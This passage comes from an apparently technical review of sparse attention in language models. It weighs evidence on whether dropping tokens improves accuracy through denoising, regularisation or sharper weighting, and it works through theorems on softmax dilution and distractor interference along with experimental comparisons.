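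Xiu and colleagues measured how often the indexer in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp chose the tokens with the highest weights under dense attention, and found an overlap of about 60%. This low overlap overstates how much attention the model loses. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which builds on the same indexer, reports an overlap of 56 to 66% in four layers during a needle test, but the selected tokens still held 95 to 98% of the dense attention. The indexer selected the few tokens with large weights and missed others whose weights were tiny.

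Several current models use the indexer or a descendant of it. *DeepSeek Sparse Attention* (Raschka) shows that GLM-5 adopted the design. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 combines a lightweight indexer with compressed keys and values. These models show that sparse attention is workable at scale, but a released model provides results only for SS.

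### Sparse-trained models run with dense attention

Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, fill the cell that most studies leave empty. Their method summarises each chunk of 64 tokens as one vector and scores the summaries against the query. Instead of keeping a fixed number of chunks, it converts the scores to weights with entmax, a relative of the softmax that can give a weight of exactly zero. In the version they use at inference,

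wⱼ = max(0, sⱼ/2 − τ)²

where the method sets τ so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for which the softmax gave weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, now give 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0. The model drops every chunk with zero weight. It then computes softmax attention over the tokens in the remaining chunks, with a bonus for tokens in the higher-weighted ones. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the ordinary training signal can reach the selector.

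Huang and colleagues started from dense-trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They continued training one copy of each with dense attention and another with DashAttention, using the same 16,000-token texts, and then briefly fine-tuned both copies. They ran the sparse-trained copies both with about 75% of the chunks dropped and with dense attention. They tested the models on RULER and on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks that includes recall, question answering, citation and summarisation.

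| Test and model size | DD | SD | SS | Training effect (SD − DD) | Filtering effect (SS − SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 1B | 66.6 | 70.4 | 64.9 | +3.8 | −5.5 |
| RULER, 3B | 69.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | +2.7 | −4.2 |
| RULER, 8B | 85.3 | 86.7 | 83.6 | +1.4 | −3.1 |
| HELMET, 1B | 32.5 | 33.8 | 31.2 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| HELMET, 3B | 37.4 | 37.0 | 34.3 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| HELMET, 8B | 47.7 | 48.7 | 46.9 | +1.0 | −1.8 |

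In five of the six comparisons, the sparse-trained model beat the dense-trained one when both used dense attention. At 8 billion parameters, the sparse-trained model averaged 48.7 on HELMET and the dense-trained model averaged 47.7. Neither model dropped any tokens at inference, so the gain must come from training. Filtering at inference lowered the sparse-trained model's score in all six comparisons, even though the model had adapted to filtering during training.

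Comparing SS only with DD could have misleadingly suggested a benefit from filtering here. When Huang and colleagues varied how much the 8B model dropped, its HELMET score slightly exceeded the dense-trained baseline at low to moderate sparsity, but the same weights had already scored 48.7 without dropping anything. At about 90% sparsity, the score fell to 39.4.

The individual training effects are less certain than the overall pattern. The spacing of the RULER scores implies 50 prompts for each of 13 tasks, or 650 in total. If 8% of the answers changed, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.1 points, so the 1.4-point gain at 8B could be chance. The six comparisons also involve only three pairs of models, with a single score for each setting, so they don't show how much a new training run would change the results. The filtering losses are larger and all in the same direction.

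The study also shows that the training route matters a lot. Huang and colleagues trained NSA models for comparison, and the 8B one scored 55.0 on RULER, 30 points below dense attention. They used unofficial code and converted a dense model instead of training from scratch, and they consider NSA's summarising network hard to add to a pretrained model. NSA's original gain may therefore require sparse attention from the start of training.

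### Fine-tuning with top-k attention

Running a sparse-trained model densely removes filtering at inference, but the model may have learned during training to give irrelevant tokens less weight. Attention entropy is one way to look for such a change:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

Entropy is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one token and reaches log N when it spreads its weight evenly over N tokens.

Xiu and colleagues repeated the instruction fine-tuning of a long-context, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the original data, but restricted each query to the 1% of keys with the highest scores. The new model did better than the original on HELMET at 8,000 tokens when both used top-k attention during decoding. This compares SS with DS, so it shows that sparse training helps a model cope with sparse decoding, not that sparse attention is better than dense.

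The new model's attention entropy was also lower on most tasks. Xiu and colleagues measured it across all heads and separately for retrieval heads, which copy evidence from the context, during both prefilling and decoding. When entropy is lower, the tokens that top-k attention drops hold less of the weight, so dropping them does less harm. Lower entropy might also help a sparse-trained model that runs with dense attention, since a more concentrated head gives less weight to distractors even if it can attend to them. Huang and colleagues' result is compatible with this form of the denoising explanation. However, lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy, because a head can concentrate on the wrong token.

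### Focus and its three proposed causes

Yao and colleagues offer three explanations for the gain from their learned-grouping method, Focus, in the smallest GPT-2 model: fewer tokens compete in the softmax, so relevant tokens get more weight; irrelevant tokens no longer add noise to the output; and the restriction prevents the model from memorising accidental long-range patterns in its training data. They did not run an experiment that isolates any of the three.

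Another experiment by Yao and colleagues counts against all of these explanations. Focus keeps its groups of tokens about equal in size with a procedure called Sinkhorn normalisation, which it repeats ten times by default. With only three repetitions, one group received 95 to 97% of the tokens, so nearly every token could interact with nearly every other. They describe this as effectively full attention. Yet after fine-tuning, this model had a perplexity of 29.9, the lowest of the 16 configurations they tried and 1.5 below the dense baseline.

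The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on excluding tokens. It may come from another part of the procedure. In these experiments, Focus trains its grouping vectors before fine-tuning the whole model, and its gates rescale the scores of distant tokens.

A test with frozen GPT-2 weights has a similar problem. Keeping 60% of the token pairs gave a perplexity of 41.3, slightly better than the original model's 42.8. But keeping all the pairs gave 47.2, when it should have reproduced 42.8 exactly. Some other difference between the runs must account for this discrepancy of 4.4, which is larger than the reported gain of 1.5.

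The benefit of sparse attention disappeared in the larger GPT-2 models, and a sparse 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch only matched its dense counterpart (13.82 against 13.89). Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models are less susceptible to noisy attention. If memorising accidental patterns were the main problem, larger models should benefit more from restricting attention, because they can memorise more.

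### Sparse attention as regularisation

Regularisation is any restriction during training that helps a model do better on new data, often by making it harder to memorise the training data. *DropAttention* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied regularisation directly to attention by setting randomly chosen attention weights to zero during training and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The model used dense attention at inference, so the experiment compares a form of SD with DD.

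Randomly dropping attention during training raised accuracy on movie reviews from 76.9% to 78.8%. In English-to-German translation, all 12 settings tested beat the baseline's score of 27.30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the best reached 28.32. Random dropping can't filter out irrelevant tokens, because it removes relevant ones just as often. Lin and colleagues wanted the model to use more of its context and rely less on a few words. The models were small and the texts were short, but the result shows that restricting attention during training can improve a model that later uses full attention.

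Fan and Tan give the regularisation account a mathematical form. If each position can read only M of L tokens, the model can represent fewer functions. They measure the size of this class by its Rademacher complexity, which is high if some function in the class can closely fit random labels. For n training sequences, they prove that

Rₙ ≤ Cγ √(M/n) · (√log(3eL/M) + √π/2)

where γ is the maximum length of a token's vector and C is a constant. A lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that accuracy on new data will be close to accuracy on the training data. With L at 1,024, reducing M from 1,024 to 32 cuts the bound to about a quarter.

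The cost is the discarded mass, α. Fan and Tan measure the distance between the dense and sparse weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends only on α:

D = log 2 + ½(1 − α) log(1 − α) − ½(2 − α) log(2 − α)

It rises from 0 at α = 0 to log 2 at α = 1, and rises faster as α grows. A smaller M therefore tightens the guarantee but tends to move the output further from dense attention's.

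The bound covers much less than practical sparse attention. It assumes that the readable positions are fixed in advance, whereas most selectors choose them for each query. It also assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the input, so it describes only fixed averages of token vectors. The assumption of fixed positions holds for a window of neighbouring tokens but not for keeping the highest-weighted tokens, which discarded far less attention mass than the window in Fan and Tan's GPT-2 measurements.

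Fan and Tan also prove that α tends to grow with context length when M grows more slowly than L. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, which rules out attention sinks and clusters of related tokens. They present the result as a baseline. In GPT-2, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss was ten to a thousand times the measured loss.

Even if its assumptions hold, the theory doesn't directly explain DashAttention's gain. The bound applies to a model that reads M tokens, but the gain appeared when the model read every token. For regularisation to explain the gain, it would have to lead training to different weights, as it does for Lin and colleagues.

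The NSA results also fit the regularisation account poorly. Regularisation usually raises the training loss and improves results on new data, but the NSA model had a lower training loss than the dense model. Large models are also usually pretrained on each text only about once, which leaves little memorisation for regularisation to prevent.

### Sparse training that matches or trails dense training

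Some models trained with sparse attention are no more accurate overall than dense models. Lai and colleagues compared a dense model with two sparse ones, one trained with sparse attention throughout and one converted partway through training. The model trained with sparse attention throughout did best on many mathematics, image, video and long-context retrieval tests, but overall both sparse models performed about as well as the dense one. After about 140 billion further tokens of long-context training, the converted model was still close to the dense baseline on HELMET and RULER.

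*AdaSplash-2* (2026) reports results for DD, DS and SS using a 1-billion-parameter model, with entmax replacing softmax in the attention computation itself. Switching the dense-trained model to entmax lowered its scores on short tests. Continued training with entmax brought it roughly level with models trained from scratch with either function, so sparse training here recovered the loss from the switch but gave no further gain.

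Fu and colleagues found that block-sparse models scored clearly lower than dense ones. They trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 24 billion tokens. The dense and block-sparse models had the same kind of gates on their heads, which removed one advantage NSA had over its baseline. Dense attention averaged 39.7 on ten general tests. Block-sparse attention averaged 36.3 when each head read a quarter of its stored tokens, 35.5 with a sixteenth and 32.4 with a sixty-fourth. On eight LongBench tasks, two block-sparse models scored 26.3 and 27.6, against 32.1 for dense attention.

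Their selector was fairly crude, which may explain part of the loss. It ranked blocks by their mean keys and reused each selection for 32 queries. It also kept a fixed fraction of the text, so it could drop blocks even from prompts short enough for NSA to attend to in full.

Fu and colleagues' method, NAMOH, sends each token to only some of the heads, and each head attends only to the tokens sent to it. With 8 of 32 heads active per token, NAMOH scored 32.7 on LongBench, just above the dense model's 32.1. But NAMOH also renumbers the tokens within each head, so distant tokens appear closer together. When Fu and colleagues kept the original position numbers, the score fell to 31.1, below the dense model's.

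## Working out how much irrelevant tokens can dilute a head's output

In most tests, dropping tokens from a trained model has changed accuracy only slightly or lowered it, whereas the denoising explanation predicts a gain. From the softmax formula, we can calculate the largest gain possible in one head and how often a selector can miss the evidence before that gain disappears.

### How dropping tokens changes the output

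Split the tokens that a head reads into those a selector keeps and those it drops. Let u be the average of the kept tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention, and let w be the same average for the dropped tokens. Then

dense output = (1 − α)u + αw

sparse output = u

where α is the discarded mass. Dropping tokens therefore does two things at once. It removes αw, which is the dropped tokens' contribution, and it enlarges the kept tokens' contribution from (1 − α)u to u. In total the output changes by α(u − w). Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove this for selectors that keep the highest-weighted tokens, and the same algebra works for any other choice.

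If a selector discards a fraction α of the attention mass and no value vector is longer than C, the head's output changes by at most 2αC. Discarding 0.05 of the mass therefore changes the output by at most a tenth of the longest value vector's length.

Concentrated attention makes both effects smaller. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then keeps only the first. Dropping the other two removes 0.4 of the total weight and raises the kept token's weight by 0.4. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, both changes are only 0.2. This example comes from *SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which found that sparse fine-tuning concentrates attention in video-generating models too. The fine-tuning reduced the output error at 40% sparsity from 0.49 to 0.41.

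Whether the dropped part does harm depends on the direction of w. The table shows four cases with two-dimensional values. In each case, u is (1, 0) and the selector discards 0.4 of the attention mass.

| Dropped average, w | Dense output | Sparse output | Effect of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) | Same direction, 1.7 times as long |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | A sideways component disappears |
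| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None |
| (−1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) | Same direction, 5 times as long |

The dropped tokens add a new direction that later layers could use as if it were information only when w is (0, 1). When w is zero, they add nothing to the head's output, but they still weaken its effect because the output is shorter relative to the rest of the residual stream.

The average of the dropped values can be close to zero because the values cancel. If 10,000 values of equal length and weight pointed in independent random directions, their average would be about 1% as long as one of them. Real values cancel less completely. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the cosine between pairs of value vectors, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. With attention sinks excluded, the median was about 0.1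 in LLaMA and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. The average of many vectors of length 1 with a mean cosine of c has a length of about √c. If the means are close to these medians, the average's length levels off at about 0.3 in LLaMA and Mistral and 0.6 in Gemma as tokens are added.

That remainder may do less harm than its length suggests. If the evidence token's value also contains the common direction, that direction appears in both u and w and largely cancels in u − w. The irrelevant tokens then mostly replace what is specific to the evidence with what all content tokens share.

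The weighted average of the dropped tokens' values is also close to zero when most of their attention weight belongs to a sink, whose value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that once a head concentrates on one position, the remaining tokens have too little weight to cancel out its value. Dropping a sink therefore enlarges the head's output without removing any noise.

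Some designers regard the dropped tokens' contribution as a loss and try to restore it. *MC-Sparse* (2026) studies diffusion transformers, which generate images or video, and finds that low-weight tokens contribute enough to leave a gap between sparse and dense outputs even with oracle selection. Its method stores the gap at one step of generation and adds it back at later steps. *Delta Attention* (2025) computes dense attention for regularly spaced queries and adds the difference between their dense and sparse outputs to the outputs of nearby queries. If the dropped tokens contributed mainly noise, these corrections would put the noise back and lower accuracy. Comparing a sparse model's accuracy with and without the correction would therefore directly test whether dropping tokens removes noise.

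### One evidence token among equal distractors

Suppose one evidence token scores Δ above N distractors that all have the same score. Its weight is

a = 1 / (1 + N e^(−Δ))

When Δ is 8, the evidence gets as much attention weight as about 2,981 distractors combined, since e⁸ ≈ 2,981. It therefore gets most of the weight in a short context but not in a long one. The table compares dense attention with a selector that keeps the evidence and 256 distractors.

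| Distractors | Evidence weight, dense | Evidence weight, filtered | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 97% |

Dilution this severe occurs in trained models. In a retrieval model that Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, the correct document's share of one layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew.

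The last column allows for mistakes by the selector. When the selector drops the evidence, the evidence gets no weight. If this happens in a share η of cases, the expected weight after filtering is (1 − η) × 0.92. With 1,000 distractors, this falls to the dense weight of 0.75 when η is about 19%.

These break-even rates equal the discarded mass, α. Filtering that keeps the evidence raises its weight from a to a/(1 − α). If the selector misses the evidence with probability η, the expected weight is (1 − η)a/(1 − α), which exceeds a only if η is less than α. A selector that preserves 95% of the attention mass therefore raises the expected weight only if it misses the evidence less than 5% of the time. Large gains require discarding a lot of mass, which most training-free methods are designed to avoid.

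As Fan and Tan showed, selectors with a fixed budget tend to discard more as the context grows. Tzachristas and colleagues calculate how many tokens a selector must keep if scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To limit the discarded mass to ε, the share it has to keep is about

1 − Φ(σ + Φ⁻¹(ε))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an ε of 5%, that is 36% of the tokens when σ is 2 and 9% when σ is 3, at any context length. A budget of 2,048 tokens meets the target at σ = 3 only up to about 23,000 tokens. Beyond that, dilution gives filtering more to gain, while the selector has to find the evidence among more candidates. The scores that Tzachristas and colleagues measured in BERT, an early language model, had more extreme values than a normal distribution, so these shares are only rough.

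Expected weight also differs from accuracy. If the model answers correctly whenever the evidence has more than half the weight, dense attention already succeeds at 1,000 distractors, and filtering can only lower accuracy. At 10,000 distractors, dense attention always fails, so any selector that sometimes finds the evidence improves on it.

### Why softmax weights must flatten

Equal distractors are a special case, but dilution is not. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that it happens whenever the scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose all n scores lie between m and M. The numerator of any token's weight is at most e^M, and the denominator is at least n times e^m, so

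aⱼ ≤ e^(M − m) / n

As n grows with the range of scores fixed, every attention weight falls towards zero. Veličković and colleagues also show that a transformer's scores cannot grow without limit to prevent this. Its vocabulary is finite, so its input vectors come from a bounded set. The feed-forward layers are continuous functions, which map bounded closed sets to bounded closed sets, and attention only averages vectors. Queries and keys, and therefore their dot products, stay within fixed limits however long the text is.

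How soon the flattening matters depends on the spread M − m, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads on about 4,000 tokens of code. In Gemma 2B, the average across heads was 5.7 and the largest was 14.8. With a spread of 5.7, no token can receive more than about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens. With a spread of 14.8, one token could still receive 96% of the weight among 100,000. The largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and a head like that could stay sharp in any context a real model will read. Dilution at practical lengths therefore varies from head to head.

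The proof covers softmax attention over the whole context. Veličković and colleagues list local attention and the explicit removal of tokens among the ways around it. A selector that always keeps the same number of tokens also avoids the theorem, because n, the number of tokens in the softmax, stops growing. If a selector keeps a sixteenth of the context, the attention weights still flatten, but the context has to be 16 times as long before they flatten to the same degree.

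Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set. The model was trained on sets of up to 16 items, and at those sizes it was right 98.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.8% with 1,024 items and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights whenever they were too evenly spread raised these figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. In a large set, the correct item does not always score highest, and when it doesn't, sharpening moves weight towards the wrong item.

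### The strongest distractor

A theorem in Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, deals with this problem. It assumes that:

- one evidence item has a score of at most γ;
- N distractors have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ;
- the model's accuracy is at most a₀ (chance, for example) when the evidence gets less than a share ρ of the weight.

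Let b = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where τ is the softmax temperature, a number that divides every score. A single distractor scoring above b is enough to push the evidence below ρ. The probability that all N distractors stay below b is Φ(b/σ)^N, so

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^N

When ρ is one half, b equals γ. If a₀ is 0 and the evidence scores four standard deviations above the average distractor, accuracy can be at most 97% with 1,000 distractors, 73% with 10,000 and 4% with 100,000. To keep this limit from falling, the margin γ must grow at least as fast as σ√(2 log N), which rises slowly, from 3.7σ at 1,000 distractors to 4.8σ at 100,000.

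That rate is a minimum, since the proof considers only the strongest distractor. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that the other distractors combined can also outweigh the evidence. With σ and τ both at 1, the exponentials of 100,000 distractor scores add up to about 165,000, so the evidence would need a score of about 12 to get half the weight. A margin large enough to beat only the strongest distractor would leave the evidence heavily diluted.

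N in the theorem is the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. A long novel may contain very few such distractors for a sentence about a bridge's opening year, while a table of 300 opening years contains 299 for any one entry.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumption about scores in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B by measuring the logarithm of the attention on each distractor sentence. The values were not normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they were not independent either. Even so, in Llama the largest standardised value averaged 93 to 97% of √(2 log N). This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the formula overstates the expected maximum of independent normal scores when N is small. For N = 100 that maximum is 2.51, but the observed average was 2.96, so strong distractors could dilute the output more than the theorem assumes.

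### A gate that sometimes misses

The same paper extends the theorem to a gate that passes on at most K distractors and misses the evidence with probability η:

accuracy ≤ η + a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^K

Ghaffari and colleagues call η a penalty, but here it raises the limit on accuracy, because their proof allows for a correct answer every time the gate misses. Their assumptions support a tighter bound. Evidence that the gate drops has no weight, so accuracy in those cases is at most a₀, which gives

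accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − η)(1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^K

Suppose the margin is 4σ and the gate leaves 256 distractors. The gate then raises this limit if it misses the relevant token less than 2% of the time when there are 1,000 distractors before filtering, less than 27% of the time when there are 10,000, and less than 96% of the time when there are 100,000.

Both versions assume that the surviving distractors have ordinary scores, but a selector that ranks tokens by attention score keeps the highest-scoring ones. Such a selector can undo dilution by thousands of weak tokens but leaves the most harmful distractor in place. A gate needs information other than the attention score to remove that distractor.

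Ghaffari and colleagues tried such a gate with GPT-4.1. For each of 100 questions, they hid the two paragraphs needed to answer it among distractors, in prompts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The gate ranked paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that scores text by the words it shares with the question, and gave the model only the top 16. Without the gate, accuracy hardly changed as prompts grew to 32,000 tokens, and the gate gave no detectable benefit up to that length.

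At 512,000 tokens, the model answered 57 of 100 questions correctly from the full prompt and 59 with the gate. Correct answers rose from 47 to 56 on the 79 questions where the gate kept both evidence paragraphs, but fell from 10 to 3 on the other 21. Passing on 192 paragraphs instead of 16 kept the evidence for 93 questions and raised the total to 64, though this gain of seven over the full prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Because the gate deletes text from the prompt, the model also reads a much shorter input, so the benefit may not come from attention weights.

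### Experiments with embedded decoys

Three experiments by Ghaffari and colleagues test whether confusable distractors matter more than the length of the context. In one, they hid a fact in passages from a novel, along with several decoys that had the same wording but different values. GPT-4o found the fact in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer came from one of the decoys. But ten trials per length are too few to establish a decline, and accuracy levelled off at 80% instead of continuing to fall towards chance.

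Another experiment produced a much steeper fall. Gemma-3-4B had to report a secret code hidden among other sentences. With ordinary filler it was always right, even among 400 sentences. Ghaffari and colleagues then used 50 filler sentences and replaced some of them with copies of the sentence containing the code, changing only the code. They ran 15 trials at each setting.

| Decoys | Correct answers | Expected from a random choice among the codes |
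|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues interpret this as support for the effective number of distractors. But if the sentences differ only in the code, nothing marks one code as correct, so the model can only guess, and its accuracy is close to chance. When the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", the question had a clear answer and accuracy stayed at 100%.

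The best evidence comes from questions that remained answerable. Each prompt had 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked for one fact about a fictional character. With unrelated filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. When all 300 records used the same template for different characters, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. The number of records was the same, so their content must explain any real difference. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and it rests on four errors in 36 answers, after about a third of all calls to Claude had failed. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, including in its two wrong answers, so those errors don't look like failures to find the evidence.

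### Scaling scores with the length of the context

A model can also counter dilution without removing tokens, by multiplying its attention scores to widen the evidence's margin over the distractors. If the distractors all have equal scores, the evidence keeps its weight when that margin grows by log N. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) let a small language model learn a separate multiplier for each context size, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithm. Nakanishi's method, SSMax, therefore multiplies each score by s log N, where each head learns its own s. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, cites a theoretical analysis showing that scaling by log N is necessary to keep attention sharp as the context grows.

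Multiplying a score by s log N turns its exponential into a power of N. For evidence that scores Δ above N equal distractors, the weight becomes, as Gollapudi and colleagues note,

a = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

If sΔ is greater than 1, the weight rises towards 1 as N grows. If sΔ is less than 1, the weight still falls towards zero, but more slowly than with ordinary softmax. To compare the two methods, we can set s to about 0.145, so that they give the same weight at 1,000 distractors.

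| Distractors | Δ = 8, softmax | Δ = 8, SSMax | Δ = 5, softmax | Δ = 5, SSMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | 0.04 |

At a margin of 8, SSMax prevents dilution and keeps every token readable, so it can't exclude the evidence as a selector can. It doesn't help when a distractor scores higher than the evidence, because it widens that gap too. In the extreme-value theorem, the bound doesn't depend on temperature when ρ is one half, so sharpening doesn't change the limit on accuracy.

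## Testing whether removal or sharper weighting produces the gain

Filtering and sharpening can give the evidence exactly the same attention weight. Take the evidence token that scores 8 above 10,000 equal distractors, which gets a weight of 0.23 under dense attention. Dropping all but 256 of the distractors raises this to 0.92, and so does keeping every token and multiplying the scores by 1.46. In general, the two methods match when the multiplier is

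c = 1 + log(N/K) / Δ

where N is the number of distractors, K is the number that the selector keeps and Δ is the evidence's lead in score. Higher accuracy under sparse attention therefore doesn't show that the model needed to lose any tokens.

The two methods differ when a distractor is strong. If one distractor scores 1 above the evidence, it starts with 2.7 times the evidence's weight. Filtering leaves this ratio unchanged if it keeps both, but it can also drop the evidence altogether. Sharpening raises the ratio between any two weights to the power c, which here increases it to 4.3.

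### Four controls

Researchers who find a gain from sparse attention can run the same model again in four ways.

| Control | What the denoising explanation predicts | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the evidence | Accuracy rises to about its level in a short prompt | The other tokens did little harm, or removing them does harm of its own |
| Drop the same number of random tokens | No gain | An equal gain would mean that the choice of tokens doesn't matter |
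| Drop the evidence and keep the distractors | Accuracy falls sharply | The model knew the answer already, or other tokens carry the information |
| Sharpen the weights and keep every token | A smaller gain than from removal | An equal gain would mean that concentration is enough |

The break-even rule for selectors predicts that the random control will leave the evidence's expected weight unchanged if attention is spread widely. A selector that drops a random share f of the tokens loses a single evidence token with probability f, but it also discards about f of the attention mass, which offsets the loss on average. A stricter control keeps the evidence and drops only distractors, chosen at random. Even this random removal should help if the problem is dilution by many weak tokens.

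Dropping the evidence is a weaker test when the method selects tokens only during decoding, since later tokens may already carry the evidence's information.

### Keeping only the evidence

Masking everything except the evidence can itself lower performance, which complicates what seems the most direct test of removal. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which Llama and Mistral models could attend only to the evidence and the question, with masked tokens between them. Performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama's performance fell by 50%, compared with 19.4% when visible spaces filled the gap. The paper concludes that length alone lowers performance.

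Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added the missing condition, in which the same filler stays visible. Each prompt contained one sentence stating a secret code, surrounded by random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96 to 99% of trials. When Liu masked the filler without changing the position numbers, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54%.

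The filler was irrelevant by any ordinary standard, yet masking it lowered the score by more than 40 points. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap in position numbers, which does not occur in training. The mask left the first tokens visible, so the loss of an attention sink is an unlikely cause. The drop varies between models and was much less severe in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

An evidence-only run can therefore understate how much harm the distractors did. A researcher could also delete the distractors and renumber the remaining tokens, or replace the distractors with neutral text of the same length. Sparse attention methods that keep the original positions may lose some accuracy for the same reason, although most also keep a stretch of recent tokens, which Liu's mask did not.

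In Liu's other experiments, a filter could have improved accuracy only slightly on questions with a clear answer. Statements of the same form as the evidence, such as codes for other objects, hardly affected the five models tested. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy stayed between 97 and 100% as long as no statement gave a second code for the object in question. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 52% when at least one statement did, but the models could then only guess which code was correct, as in the decoy experiment with Gemma-3-4B.

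Much of the paper's evidence about attention also depends on the rivals. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the attention weight on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how well each model predicted the code, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8%. In prompts without a rival, attention on the evidence explained only 2 to 10%. Liu didn't change the attention weights directly, so these figures don't show that raising the weight would have improved the answer.

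### A retrieval model that fails under dense attention

Removal and sharpening are easier to compare where dense attention fails badly, because a remedy then has a lot of room to improve accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues studied such a case with BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned to work as a search engine. Its prompt contains up to 10,000 documents, each with a random four-digit code, followed by a question. The model has to output the code of the document that answers the question.

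Each document's tokens attend only to one another, while the question attends to the whole collection. Position numbers restart at the beginning of every document, and the question always starts at position 300. A fall in accuracy on a larger collection therefore can't be due to positions that were absent from training. However, the model trained with only 256 documents at a time, so in a larger collection more documents compete for the question's attention than in training.

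The main test uses 400 search queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. Each query has one correct document and 24 hard negatives, which are wrong documents that another model rated as close matches. Together these make up the full collection of 10,000 documents. The smaller collections keep all 400 correct documents but only a random sample of the hard negatives, so a collection of 500 documents includes an average of 0.25 hard negatives per query. From 500 to 10,000 documents, the collection grows 20-fold, while the number of hard negatives per query grows almost 100-fold.

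Gollapudi and colleagues split the output of layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of its answer, into a part from the correct document and a part from everything else.

| Documents | Length of the whole output | Length of the correct document's part | Ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 0.68 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.0 | 7.6 | 0.18 | 43.8% |
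| 5,000 | 36.9 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 30.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The whole output shrinks by only 36%, so the layer still adds a vector of similar size to the residual stream. Most of that vector now comes from the text of wrong documents, with the ratio rising from 0.28 to 0.87. The median cosine similarity between outputs for different questions also rises, from 0.47 to 0.90, as expected from averages over thousands of the same documents. The model still produced 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it doesn't fall back on a single default answer.

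Dilution from adding more documents explains less than half of this collapse on a logarithmic scale. In the six heads of layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal, the correct document's attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds against all the other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. A collection 20 times as large would by itself reduce those odds by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 comes from the correct document's score falling relative to the others.

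Some of that factor may reflect the hard negatives, but the question's vector must also have changed. The correct document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, even though each document is encoded separately and its keys don't depend on the rest of the collection. The documents' codes differed between collections, but this changed the score by at most 0.17. Earlier layers had probably mixed material from wrong documents into the question's vector, which made it a poorer match for the right one. Dilution in one layer can then make the next layer's scores worse, an effect that the calculation for a single head leaves out.

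### What individual heads still rank first

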